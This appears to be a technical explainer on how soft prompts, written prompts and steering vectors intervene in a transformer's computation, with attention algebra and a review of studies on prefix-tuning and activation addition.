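# Soft prompts as activation interventions, and where prompting ends and steering begins

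## What a prompt, a soft prompt and a steering vector each change in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its output depends on its input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Prompting changes the input, for example by adding an instruction to a question. Activation steering changes the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the input. Neither method changes the weights. Any direct change to the activations is an activation intervention. Soft prompts fall between prompting and steering because they take the place of words in the input but consist of numbers found by an optimiser, which usually don't correspond to any word.

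One can try to make a model answer an English question in German with a prompt, a soft prompt or a steering vector. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, "How can I improve my time management skills?" and added a vector to its internal state. The answer began "Hier sind einige Tipps" (here are some tips). Asking for German in the prompt often works too, but the request enters the network at a different place from the vector.

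### One token's path through the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer, or layer 0, then replaces each token with a vector of d numbers that it looks up in a table. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, d is 1,600. The table entry for "skills" is the same whether the question is about time management or football.

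From there on the network keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a small network known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, sets this out in two equations, which leave aside some rescaling steps. With hᵢ for the vector at position i as it enters a layer, they amount to:

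hᵢ′ = hᵢ + attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ″ = hᵢ′ + mlp(hᵢ′)

The next layer receives hᵢ″. Each part adds its output to the sum, so a change to hᵢ at one layer is still there at the next, although later layers may add something that cancels it.

Attention needs a closer look, since no other part of the network lets one position affect another. At every position the layer multiplies the vector by three trained matrices and obtains a query qᵢ = W_Q hᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K hᵢ and a value uᵢ = W_V hᵢ. To update position i, it compares the query there with the key at each position j up to and including i:

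aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_k)

attention(h₁, …, hᵢ) = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ uⱼ

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and d_k is the dimension of a key vector. A position whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, so its value makes up much of what position i receives. Another trained matrix, W_O, maps the result back into the residual stream. A layer runs several of these "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices. Positions after i contribute nothing, because the model generates text from left to right.

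After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model samples a token, appends it to the text and runs again. For the model to answer the time-management question in German, something has to raise the score of "Hier" above that of "Here" at that position.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model's computation with x₀ = E(s) for the embedding of a text s, xₜ₊₁ = ℓₜ₊₁(xₜ) for each layer, and U(x_T) for the step from the last vector to the next token. A written prompt changes s, a soft prompt adds extra vectors alongside the output of E, and a steering vector changes some xₜ between two layers.

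### A written instruction

In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forcing a model to answer in any of 32 languages, Gurgurov and colleagues appended "Respond in German" to the question. The embedding table supplies vectors for these extra tokens, and the layers process them like any others. An instruction of x tokens leaves x pairs of keys and values in memory at each layer. The query of each newly generated token has to attend over these pairs, as Wu (2025) notes in *On representation steering*, so the instruction keeps affecting the answer after it has begun.

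An instruction can alter the vectors at the question's tokens only if it comes before the question, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An instruction placed after the question can affect only its own vectors and those of the answer.

A hard prompt is any prompt made of vocabulary tokens, whether a person wrote it or a search algorithm found it. Models do not always keep following hard prompts. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that even strong models told to write in a particular language can drift back into English or another well-resourced language over long texts.

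### A soft prompt

A soft prompt drops the requirement that the additional input be words. It is a sequence of p vectors, each as long as a token's embedding, that enters at layer 0 together with the embedded question. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, write the embedded question as a matrix X and the soft prompt as a matrix P. The network receives the joined matrix [P; X] and runs as usual. Prompt tuning is their name for the method that finds P while the weights stay frozen. For German answers the procedure would go roughly like this:

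1. Collect English questions x with good German answers y, and choose starting values for P. Random numbers are possible, and so are the embeddings of real words, such as those of "Respond in German".
2. Run the model on P, x and y together and measure how improbable it made each token of the German answer. The loss is L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).
3. Work back from the output to the input with the chain rule (backpropagation) to get the derivative of L with respect to every number in P. This calculation uses the model's weights but changes none of them.
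4. Move P a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, P ← P − η ∂L/∂P, and repeat with other examples.

Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for classification and question-answering tasks with T5, a Google model that has one stack of layers for reading the input and another for writing the output. By default they trained 100 vectors for 30,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, and kept the version that did best on held-out data. Soft prompts take little storage. Five vectors for the largest T5 contain 20,480 numbers, while the model has 11 billion weights. The method is much the same for the decoder-only models now in common use, which have a single stack. In *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), for instance, the soft prompt can start as the embeddings of an ordinary text prompt, and training then adjusts those vectors directly.

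The soft prompt P is fitted using gradients through one particular model, and nothing in the procedure keeps its vectors near the embedding of any word. If fitting started from a word's embedding, the difference between the final vector and that embedding is a vector added at layer 0.

A fitted prompt can do things that a hand-written one in the same place does not. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes a soft prompt for mathematics that closed 86.8 per cent of the gap between a frozen model's next-token probabilities and those of a teacher model trained by reinforcement learning. The soft prompt seemed mainly to make the model check intermediate results, but the best written instruction used in its place closed only 2.1 per cent of the gap. The comparison covered only a handful of instructions, so it is weak evidence about what a thorough search through text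 would find.

Gradients can also guide such a search. The greedy coordinate gradient method, which Akar builds on, uses them to shortlist vocabulary tokens for each prompt position, then tries a batch of single-token swaps and keeps the best one. PEZ updates continuous vectors much as prompt tuning does, but projects them onto the nearest token embeddings before each gradient calculation and again at the end.

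### A steering vector

Steering adds no tokens. It takes the vector that the network has computed at some layer and some position, and changes it before the next layer receives it:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α a number that sets its strength. A negative α pushes the other way.

The simplest common way to get v is the difference in means. Run the model on text with the behaviour and on text without it, record h at the same layer each time, average each set, and subtract:

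v = mean(h on German text) − mean(h on English text)

Averaging is meant to cancel out the subject matter and leave the language. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept such as "German" corresponds to a direction in activation space. Akar built v from pairs of the same question and answer in German and in English, and read h at the second-to-last token of the answer. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged over 10 million tokens of web text per language. Both methods compute the vector from the model's own activations without needing gradients, so the vector is specific to that model but has not been optimised to produce German output.

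The formula leaves three choices open, and the results depend heavily on them. One is the layer. Michaelov and colleagues expected later layers to work best for controlling output language, because earlier studies had found that output language is represented there. Kang and colleagues tried four depths in each of four models. Scores at the latest depth were close to zero at every strength, and steering language worked better at earlier layers. Gurgurov and colleagues got good results from early layers at low strength and needed more strength at later ones. It seems that the layer where a property is easiest to detect need not be the best layer at which to change it.

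The strength of a steering vector, α, has no natural unit. Kang and colleagues scaled every vector to length one and still needed α between 1 and 8 for their Llama models but between 10 and 80 for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. If α is too small, the vector has no effect, and if it is too large, it may push the model into an off-distribution state, one unlike the states that ordinary text produces. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the quality of the text can then drop even if it is in the right language.

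Steering methods also differ in which tokens they add v to. Some add it at every token of the answer as the model generates it, and others at a single position. Akar tested Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by adding vectors at four of its 26 layers, only on the chat-template tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. At α = 2, the model answered 27 of 30 English questions in German, so steering can work without adding a vector to the tokens of the question or the answer.

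The original tokens and their embeddings stay the same. The residual stream changes from the chosen layer upward, and so does every query, key and value that later layers compute from the altered vectors.

### History

Optimising the input to a frozen model became a recognised technique in 2021. In January of that year, *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) described fitting vectors at every layer. These vectors are free parameters, in effect keys and values that later tokens attend to, and the model never computes them from any input. When GPT-2 was used to turn restaurant data into sentences, a prefix amounting to 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters did about as well as retraining all the weights. Fitting vectors only at the embedding layer did worse. With ten vectors, it scored 62.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference texts, against 69.7 for the full prefix.

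Lester and colleagues, who had worked on the same idea concurrently, showed a few months later that the version with fewer trained parameters could be enough. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight English-language tasks, prompt tuning trailed full retraining for small T5 models and matched it for the largest. The two papers used different tasks and models, so their results do not contradict each other.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023). They ran a model on a pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one prompt's activations from the other's at one layer, multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added the result while the model processed a new prompt. One pair was enough, and they stressed that the method needs no optimisation. Subramani and colleagues had used gradient descent in 2022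 to find a separate steering vector for each target sentence. Difference in means averages the activations over many examples of each kind before subtracting. On German in *CLaS-Bench*, it scored 95.4 after a search for the best layer and strength, compared with 70.6 for the written instruction.

Turner and colleagues classified methods of controlling a model by where they intervene, placing soft prompting under token embeddings and steering vectors under activations. Later work has not kept to that division. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) studies trained steering vectors that are applied only to the prompt. The "steering tokens" in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) are gradient-fitted input vectors placed after the prompt, and the paper acknowledges in its supplement that "postfix tuning" is an accurate description. *Concept Tokens*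 (2026) also fits an input embedding for a frozen model, and lists Subramani's steering vectors among the more closely related methods.

An embedding is the residual stream at layer 0, and a soft prompt is a sequence of fitted embeddings. A steering vector changes the residual stream at some layer. If both methods put fitted vectors into a frozen model, how do they differ?

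## A soft prompt written as a vector added at the embedding layer

Any soft prompt can be written exactly as a set of vectors added to the embeddings of ordinary tokens. Described this way, a soft prompt is an activation intervention at the embedding layer. The same description fits every other kind of prompt, which limits what we can conclude from it.

### The placeholder identity

Take a soft prompt of m vectors, p₁ to pₘ, and a question whose tokens have the embeddings x₁ to xₙ.

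1. Choose any token from the vocabulary, such as a space, to act as a placeholder that reserves a position. Call its embedding e, and put m copies of the token in front of the question. The embedding layer now outputs e, …, e, x₁, …, xₙ.
2. For each soft-prompt vector, compute the difference δⱼ = pⱼ − e.
3. Run the model on the placeholders and the question, and add δⱼ to the residual stream at layer 0, position j, before the first layer reads it.

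Position j then holds e + δⱼ = pⱼ, and the question's tokens keep their usual embeddings, so the first layer receives the same vectors as it would from the soft prompt. Each layer computes a fixed function of its input, so all later states and the next-token probabilities are also the same. This works for any P, since e can be subtracted from any vector. Position information is the same too, because pⱼ and its placeholder occupy the same place in the sequence.

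Lester and colleagues describe prompt tuning in nearly the same way, as a fixed prompt of special tokens in which training can update only the embeddings.

The choice of placeholder is arbitrary. If another token with embedding e′ replaces the space, adding e − e′ to every δⱼ keeps the model's behavior exactly the same. The length and direction of δ therefore mean little on their own. This is one difference from ordinary steering, which adds the vector v to a state h that the model computed from the user's text, rather than to an embedding the experimenter picked.

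### The same rewriting applied to words

The same three steps apply to the instruction "answer in German". The first δ is the embedding of "answer" minus e, the second is the embedding of "in" minus e, and so on. Adding them at layer 0 turns the embeddings of a row of spaces into those of the instruction. If the identity were enough to make something an activation intervention, typing a sentence into a chat window would be one too.

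*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares two runs, with and without a written instruction, at the tokens both runs share. At any layer, the activation in the prompted run equals the activation in the unprompted run plus a difference Δ, which can be computed exactly from the two runs. The paper defines Δ in two ways, as the effect accumulated over all layers so far or as the part that one layer contributes. Here too, any prompt counts as an intervention. But Δ depends on the text and the token, so it must be recomputed for each, while the δ of the placeholder identity is the same whatever the user asks.

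What sets a soft prompt apart is the set of values that δ may take. For a hard prompt, δⱼ must be the embedding of some vocabulary token minus e, so it comes from a finite list. For a soft prompt it can be any vector of the right length. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, fill in the ground between the two. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, so the vocabulary had two tokens, and gave the embeddings 128 dimensions. They then compared four kinds of prefix:

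- A hard prefix holds one of the two tokens at each position.
- A "simplex" prefix may blend the two tokens in proportions that add up to one, which leaves one free number per position.
- A "real" prefix may give the two tokens any weights, positive or negative, for two free numbers.
- A soft prompt bypasses the two tokens and sets all 128 numbers directly.

In the coin-flip networks, the first three kinds can reach only a small part of the embedding space, but large language models have many more tokens than embedding dimensions. If the token embeddings span the whole space, arbitrary weights on the vocabulary can produce any vector, so a "real" prefix could match any soft prompt. The important restriction in such a model is that each position must hold a single token instead of a mixture.

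A soft prompt is fitted and its vectors can take any value, which are two separate properties. Greedy coordinate gradient search fits a prompt against the weights, but every δⱼ it finds still corresponds to a real token. Random vectors at the placeholder positions could take any value but would not be fitted.

### Counting the free numbers on Gemma-2-2B

Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers in each embedding and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Choosing one token of a hard prompt therefore takes about 18 bits (log₂ 256,000).

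| Addition to the model | What one is free to choose |
|---|---|
| 20 hard tokens | about 360 bits |
| 20 soft-prompt vectors | 20 × 2,304 = 46,080 numbers |
| One fitted steering vector at one layer | 2,304 numbers |
| 20 placeholders, all with the same δ | 2,304 numbers |

The last row is a steering vector in the usual sense, one vector added at several positions, except that it is added at layer 0, to placeholder tokens. It is also a soft prompt whose 20 vectors are identical. A general soft prompt has 20 times as many parameters because each position gets its own δ.

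Real numbers don't convert cleanly to bits. At 16 bits per number, the soft prompt takes up 737,280 bits, about 2,000 times the hard prompt's 360, but the model may respond to only a small part of that. *Decomposed Prompt Tuning via Low-Rank Reparameterization* (2023) is based on the observation that soft prompts have a low "intrinsic rank", meaning roughly that their vectors are combinations of a few shared directions. The method writes the prompt as a product of two thin matrices and trains those. With four shared directions, a 20-vector prompt for Gemma-2-2B would need 4 × (20 + 2,304) = 9,296 numbers, about a fifth of the full 46,080.

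Lester and colleagues tested how many vectors a soft prompt needs by training prompts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 150 vectors. For most sizes of T5, a single vector was too few, and going beyond 20 brought only small gains. The largest T5 did well with one vector of 4,096 numbers. A one-vector soft prompt has exactly as many free parameters as a steering vector for the same model, but the vector goes in a different place.

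With a difference-in-means vector on Gemma-2-2B, the experimenter tunes only the layer and the strength. Trying ten strengths at each of the model's 26 layers gives 260 settings, and choosing one of them takes about 8 bits. A soft prompt can therefore be fitted to a task much more closely than a steering vector of this kind, even when both have the same number of entries.

### Adding positions and editing existing ones

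The identity compares a soft prompt with a row of m placeholders, but an ordinary input has no placeholders. Inserting them already changes the computation, because every token of the question now spreads its attention over m extra positions. A soft prompt therefore both inserts m positions and adds δ at those positions. Only the addition of δ is an activation intervention in the usual sense.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, treat added positions as the basic difference between prompting and steering, and ask when steering can imitate prompting without reserved positions. For one extra token at the end of the input, they prove that changing the last existing token can exactly reproduce an attention head's output, under a mild condition on the head's matrices. But the proof covers a single layer with the other states held fixed, and the required change depends on which token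 is attending. They leave aside equivalence for the whole model. The placeholder identity holds for the whole model without these conditions, because the placeholders already supply the extra positions.

Adding vectors to the embeddings of the user's own tokens allows a comparison of the two operations at the same layer. *DePT* (Shi and Lipani, 2023) adds such vectors while keeping the number of trained parameters fixed. On T5-base, a model with 220 million weights, ordinary prompt tuning with 100 vectors has 76,800 parameters. DePT divides the same number between a shorter soft prompt, for example 40 vectors, and a matrix of offsets that it adds to the embeddings of the input text. The offsets start at zero, so training begins from the unmodified text. The average score on five SuperGLUE tasks was 60.0 with prompt tuning and 76.5 with DePT.

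DePT attaches its offsets to positions, so the same token gets different offsets at different positions. In *ADePT*, Tang, Hu and Liu (2025) tested whether this matters by shifting the trained offsets along the sequence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a shift of 150 positions cut the score from 78.4 to 70.9. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, shifting the offsets hardly changed the score. Their method uses a small network to compute each offset from the token's embedding, so a token gets the same offset everywhere.

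They also give a reason why offsets should be able to do more than a soft prompt. In the first layer, a soft prompt doesn't change the queries and keys of the user's tokens, so it can draw attention away from those tokens but can't change how much attention one gets relative to another. Offsets added to the tokens can change this. The limit applies only in the first layer, because after that the soft prompt has altered the states of the user's tokens.

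Their results on Llama3-8B seem to support this strongly. On a set of Python programming tasks, ten soft-prompt vectors scored 18.27, and their method scored 43.22 with the same number of parameters. In that experiment the small network had a single hidden unit. Its equation then reduces to something familiar:

offset for a token with embedding x = b + max(0, w · x + c) u

Here b, u and w are trained vectors, and c is a trained number. The vector b is the same for every token, so it is a steering vector at layer 0. The vector u is a second steering vector, whose strength depends on the token. The method keeps seven of the ten soft-prompt vectors and uses the parameters of the other three for b, u and w. Moving those parameters from added positions to existing tokens more than doubled the score.

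The layer-0 steering may not account for all of the improvement. The ten-vector soft prompt on Llama3-8B did barely better than the 16.12 scored by a soft prompt on CodeGen-350M, a model less than a twentieth of its size. This suggests that training went badly, and Shi and Lipani note that prompt tuning often converges slowly and is sensitive to its starting values. The advantage also nearly vanished on T5-3B, where the averages over six tasks were 79.0 for prompt tuning, 78.4 for DePT and 79.2 for the method of Tang and colleagues. Both offset methods also keep a short soft prompt, so neither works only by editing existing tokens.

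The method in *Efficient Prompt Tuning by Multi-Space Projection and Prompt Fusion* (2024) could provide a cleaner test of how much depends on adding positions. Setting the rank of its offset matrix to zero gives ordinary prompt tuning, and setting the soft prompt's length to zero leaves only the offsets. The test would compare these two extremes at equal parameter counts, with each tuned separately.

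### Whether the insertion layer matters

So far every vector has entered at layer 0, but steering vectors usually enter at later layers. In 2023, Turner and colleagues asked whether that makes a real difference, because they worried that activation addition might just be an indirect way of inserting a word. They called this the token injection hypothesis and tested it with two experiments on GPT-2 XL.

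The first experiment used the vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", which the researchers normally recorded at layer 20 of the model's 48 and added back at layer 20 with a coefficient of 10. Given the prompt "I think you're", the model with this vector added produced a stream of insults. If the words alone were responsible, the difference between their embeddings should work as well. To test this, the researchers recorded the difference at layer 0, before any layer had processed the words, and added it at layer 20. The completions were at most very slightly angrier. A vector recorded just before layer 2 and added at layer 20 had a clear effect, but a weaker and less stable one than the normal vector. Some completions were insulting and others called the reader a very nice person. The researchers concluded that processing in the first 20 layers, and the first two in particular, contributes much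 of the vector's effect.

This is weak evidence, because they judged the completions by reading them and printed only one sample each for the embedding vector and the normal vector. The vectors also differed in size. Activations in GPT-2 XL are much smaller at the earliest layers, with a large jump between layers 0 and 2, and the paper doesn't report rescaling the early vectors to match. At its usual coefficient, the normal vector was nearly ten times as long as the state it was added to. An embedding difference with the same coefficient may have been too small to matter at layer 20. The normal anger vector also failed when they repeated the demonstration on Llama-1-13B.

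The experiment moved a vector from layer 0 to layer 20, skipping the layers that would normally process it, so even taken at face value it doesn't show that layer 0 is a poor place to intervene. A soft prompt enters at layer 0 and passes through every layer. When Turner and colleagues recorded a "weddings" vector and added it back at the same layer, it already worked at the first layer. Its effect grew up to layer 6, where over 90 per cent of completions mentioned weddings, against about 2 per cent without steering, and then declined. So an embedding difference can steer the model when added at the embedding layer. A direction recorded at one layer doesn't seem to have the same meaning at another.

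They also argued that steering differs from prompting because vectors are continuous. One can add three times the "wedding" vector to the embedding of the word "I" and subtract three times the vector for a space, and no token corresponds to the result. This distinguishes steering only from hard prompts, because a soft prompt can hold exactly that combination of embeddings.

The second experiment compared two ways of making GPT-2 XL expect text about weddings. One put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence. The other put a space there and, at layer 16, added the difference between the activations for "weddings" and for a space, with a coefficient of 1. Both were evaluated by perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. The figures are ratios to the unmodified model's perplexity, so values below 1 mean better predictions.

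| Sentences | Vector added at layer 16 | Word placed in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

Prompting with the word and adding the vector improved predictions on wedding sentences about equally, but the word made predictions on unrelated text 13 per cent worse and the vector did not. Turner and colleagues took this as good evidence that steering works at least partly by a different mechanism from prompting.

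By the placeholder identity, replacing the space with "weddings" is the same as adding the difference between the two embeddings at layer 0, so the experiment introduced one contrast at two layers. Since a token can't attend to later ones, the space had the same state at layer 16 in the steered run as in the run that supplied the vector. Subtracting that state and adding the one for "weddings" left exactly the state the word would have had, so the first position was identical in the two conditions from layer 16 upward. The sentence's tokens had different states only because, in the 16 layers below, they could attend to "weddings" in one condition and to a space in the other. On this reading, the experiment found that adding the word at layer 16 instead of layer 0 did less damage to unrelated text. One word in front of a sentence is also a crude prompt, and a written instruction might have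 done less harm.

The experiments on steering output language found that results depend on the layer, and recent work on other behaviours has found the same. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) steered a model to refuse malicious instructions and found the strongest effect at about layers 8 to 13. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that the effective layers depend strongly on the concept, so testing one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable when a good setting exists elsewhere. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), Billa found that steering Gemma-2-2B at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect in a demonstration where another layer worked. Billa chose that layer by applying the model's output matrix to its intermediate states and measuring how well the concept could be decoded from them. Across 24 concepts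 and five models, this measure correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91.

These studies steered with vectors taken from recorded activations. Such vectors are at a disadvantage at layer 0 because no layer has combined the words yet, so a difference in means reflects only which tokens are more common in one set of texts than in the other. A soft prompt's δ is trained by gradient descent through every layer above, so it can be useful at layer 0 even where a recorded difference is not.

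The effect also depends on which tokens receive the vector. *Line of Sight* (2025) steered a model that takes images and text by adding vectors at the image tokens, and found that this worked better at earlier layers. It then set the image tokens' states to zero, one layer at a time. This ruined the model's answers in the early layers but made almost no difference to their coherence after layer 12, because the text tokens already contained the image information needed for the answer. Similarly, a change at a soft prompt's positions can affect the answer only through layers in which later tokens still attend to those positions.

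## How attention carries a soft prompt to later tokens

A soft prompt and the model's answer occupy different positions in the sequence. Only attention moves information between positions, so the soft prompt can affect the answer only through attention heads at later positions.

### One head with a soft token added

Take one head at one token, and call that token's query q. Before the softmax divides by the total, each token j that the head can attend to has a weight

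wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d_k)

and the head's output is the weighted mean of the values uⱼ. Call the tokens of the user's question the content, C, and the soft tokens S. Let W_C and W_S be the total weight of each group. Without the soft prompt, the output is

old = Σ_C wⱼuⱼ / W_C

With the soft prompt, both sums have more terms:

new = (Σ_C wⱼuⱼ + Σ_S wⱼuⱼ) / (W_C + W_S)

Write λ = W_S / (W_C + W_S) for the share of attention that goes to the soft tokens, and u = Σ_S wⱼuⱼ / W_S for the weighted mean of their values. The expression then simplifies to

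new = (1 − λ) × old + λ × u

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this form for prefix-tuning, and *Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes it out for prompt tuning too.

Suppose the content is two tokens with weights 2 and 1 and values 1 and 0. The output is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 3 = 0.667. Adding a soft token with weight 3 and value 4 raises the total weight to 6, so λ = 3/6 = 0.5, and the new output is 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.333. The content tokens' shares of attention fall from 0.667 and 0.333 to 0.333 and 0.167, but their ratio is still 2 to 1.

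Subtracting the old output gives new − old = λ(u − old), which looks much like steering, since the head adds a vector to its old output and λ sets the strength. But λ depends on the query, so each token gets its own strength. Suppose another token in the same text has the same content weights, but its query matches the soft token poorly, so the soft token gets a weight of only 0.03. Then λ is about 0.01 and the output is 0.700, close to the old output of 0.667. This fits an observation in *Steer Like the LLM* that a prompt can intervene strongly at some token positions and barely at others, which a steering vector of constant strength can't reproduce.

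Each head has its own λ and u, so a soft prompt can barely affect one head while bringing λ close to 1 in another, which almost removes the content from that head's output. It can change how much each head contributes even where it can't change what the head attends to within the content.

Softmax weights are always positive, so λ is never zero. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a technical report written with the help of an AI model, proves that no soft prompt leaves an ordinary head unchanged on every input, provided the head's value and output matrices don't cancel out. A steering vector, by contrast, has a neutral setting, α = 0. One way to give a prefix such a setting is to take it out of the shared softmax. LLaMA-Adapter, as Li and colleagues describe it, computes attention over the prefix separately and multiplies the result by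 a trained gate, so the model behaves exactly as before when the gate is zero.

### Longer inputs dilute the soft prompt

The shared softmax also makes the effect of a soft prompt depend on how much other text there is. Keep the soft token of weight 3 and value 4, and repeat the two content tokens until the text is longer:

| Content tokens | Content weight | λ | Head output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.333 |
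| 20 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.970 |
| 200 | 300 | 0.01 | 0.700 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that this trade-off is the main reason prefix-tuning does badly on modern language models. A short prefix loses influence as the input grows, which matters more now that models write long chains of reasoning, and a long prefix takes attention away from the input. The same formula applies to a written instruction, but a steering vector added at every generated token has the same strength however long the text is.

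The table overstates the problem because it is calculated as if every new token matched the query as well as the old ones did. Real attention heads often put most of their weight on a few tokens, so a soft token whose key matches the query well could keep its share of the attention over a long text.

In few-shot tests on LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, Wang and colleagues found that prefix-tuning trails LoRA, a method that adds small trained matrices to the weights. Their own method, which takes the prefix out of the softmax, beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 percentage points and prefix-tuning by 29.4. It also replaces the prefix with a more flexible trained matrix, so the improvement can't be attributed to the softmax change alone.

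### What a soft prompt cannot do in the first layer

The ratio between any two content tokens' attention shares stays fixed, as the 2-to-1 ratio did in the example. A soft token adds the same term to the denominator of every content token's share and leaves the numerators unchanged, so every share is multiplied by 1 − λ. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) bases its account of what these methods can achieve on this fact. In its example, if "tomato" attends most to "salad" in some context, no prefix can change that. The paper concludes that prompts, soft prompts and prefixes can't change the relative attention over the content and can only bias the head's output.

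With one soft token, the bias moves the output towards a constant vector, the soft token's value, and the content affects only how far. With several soft tokens, u can be any weighted average of their values, so it can vary from one token to another. In practice, u seems to vary little. The researchers found that prefix positions received nearly constant shares of attention whatever the input, and they suggest that each fitted vector has to do two things that conflict, attract attention through W_K and supply a useful direction through W_V. That conflict shouldn't arise in prefix-tuning, which He and colleagues describe as having separate parameters for keys and values.

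The result assumes that the queries, keys and values of the content are the same with and without the soft prompt. This is true in the first attention layer, because they come directly from the embeddings of the user's tokens. Petrov and colleagues checked the first layer of LLaMA and found that the relative attention stayed the same, as the algebra implies.

To see how much this matters in practice, they trained a transformer with one layer and one head to sort ten digits into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91 per cent of the time. When they then tried to teach it descending order, retraining all the weights gave 85 per cent accuracy, while training a prefix of length one gave 0 per cent. The model had learned to attend to the smallest numbers first, and the prefix could not make it start with the largest.

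A prefix did much better when the model had already learned the task. The researchers trained a one-layer model with four heads on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model chose roughly at random and was right about a quarter of the time on each. A prefix fitted to one task raised accuracy on it to between 90 and 98 per cent. The researchers think that the layer solves all four tasks in parallel and the bias selects one of the answers. Since each head has its own λ, the prefix may also have helped by scaling down the heads that serve the other tasks.

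These models have only one layer, where the theorem holds exactly, so the failure at descending order was predictable. A more informative experiment took a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks and added a prefix of ten vectors at every layer. The prefix scored 93 per cent on a new task that combined two old ones, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. It scored 1 per cent on a new counting task, which replaced each number with how often it occurs in the sequence. In a four-layer model, LoRA scored 92 per cent on the counting task, while a prefix of length 12 with exactly as many trained parameters scored 0.

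The task was therefore learnable with that number of parameters, but a prefix that training fails to find might still exist. A model trained on four operations on short lists also has far fewer skills to combine than a large language model. Petrov and colleagues say it remains open how far their limits apply to models of that size. Genewein and colleagues also found targets that soft prompts couldn't reach in their coin-flip networks.

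The same paper constructs a transformer in which one soft token can select any mapping from an input token to an output token. This doesn't contradict the limit, because the attention pattern never has to change. The transformer's weights were chosen by hand so that the soft token works as a lookup table, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model.

### Content attention can shift from the second layer on

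In the second layer the assumption fails, because the first layer has added something different to each content token.

Let A be the token with λ = 0.5 and B the token with λ = 0.01. Without the soft prompt, the head outputs 0.667 for both. Suppose they are identical in every other respect, and that in the second layer a later token gives each a weight of exp(s), where s is the output from the first layer. Without the soft prompt, the later token attends to A and B equally. With it, s is 2.333 for A and 0.700 for B, so the weights are 10.3 and 2.0. The later token now attends to A about five times as much as to B, although the soft prompt left all the ratios in the first layer unchanged.

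Petrov and colleagues work out the general case for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let tᵢ be the first layer's output at token i without the soft prompt, λᵢ the share of attention that token gave to a single soft token, and μ that soft token's value. H combines the second layer's query and key matrices. Apart from a constant scale, the score that token i gives token j in the second layer is then

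(1 − λᵢ)(1 − λⱼ) tᵢᵀH tⱼ + (1 − λᵢ)λⱼ tᵢᵀH μ + λᵢ(1 − λⱼ) μᵀH tⱼ + λᵢλⱼ μᵀH μ

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The middle two terms each compare one content token with the soft token's value, which is how a vector that only biases the first layer can redirect attention in the second. H stays the same, but retraining the weights could replace it with any other matrix and so change how the layer compares two content tokens. This is why the researchers still regard prefixes as the weaker method in deep networks.

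The paper's abstract states the limit on relative attention without mentioning layers, so it is easily read as a claim about whole models. Wang and colleagues dispute that reading. They removed the prefix columns from the final-layer attention maps of prefix-tuned models, rescaled the rest, and found that the pattern over the real tokens differed considerably from that in the original models. They looked at only one example from each of two datasets, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that relative attention can never change.

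They also compared the internal states of Qwen2.5-3B at its 18th layer with and without a prefix, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical states. The score was 0.880 for a prefix of 16 positions, 0.824 for 32 and 0.796 for 64. They treat the score as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns. But a prefix moves the states even in a layer where it changes no ratio, because it adds λ(u − old) to every head's output. The scores show that longer prefixes move the model further from its usual states, but they give little information about what the heads attend to.

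### Steering a token changes four things at once

A steering vector v changes the token's own state from h to h + v. In the first layer after the insertion point, ignoring normalisation, this changes the token's query by W_Q v, its key by W_K v and its value by W_V v, and it also changes the input to the token's MLP. A soft prompt does not change any of the content tokens' queries, keys or values in that first layer.

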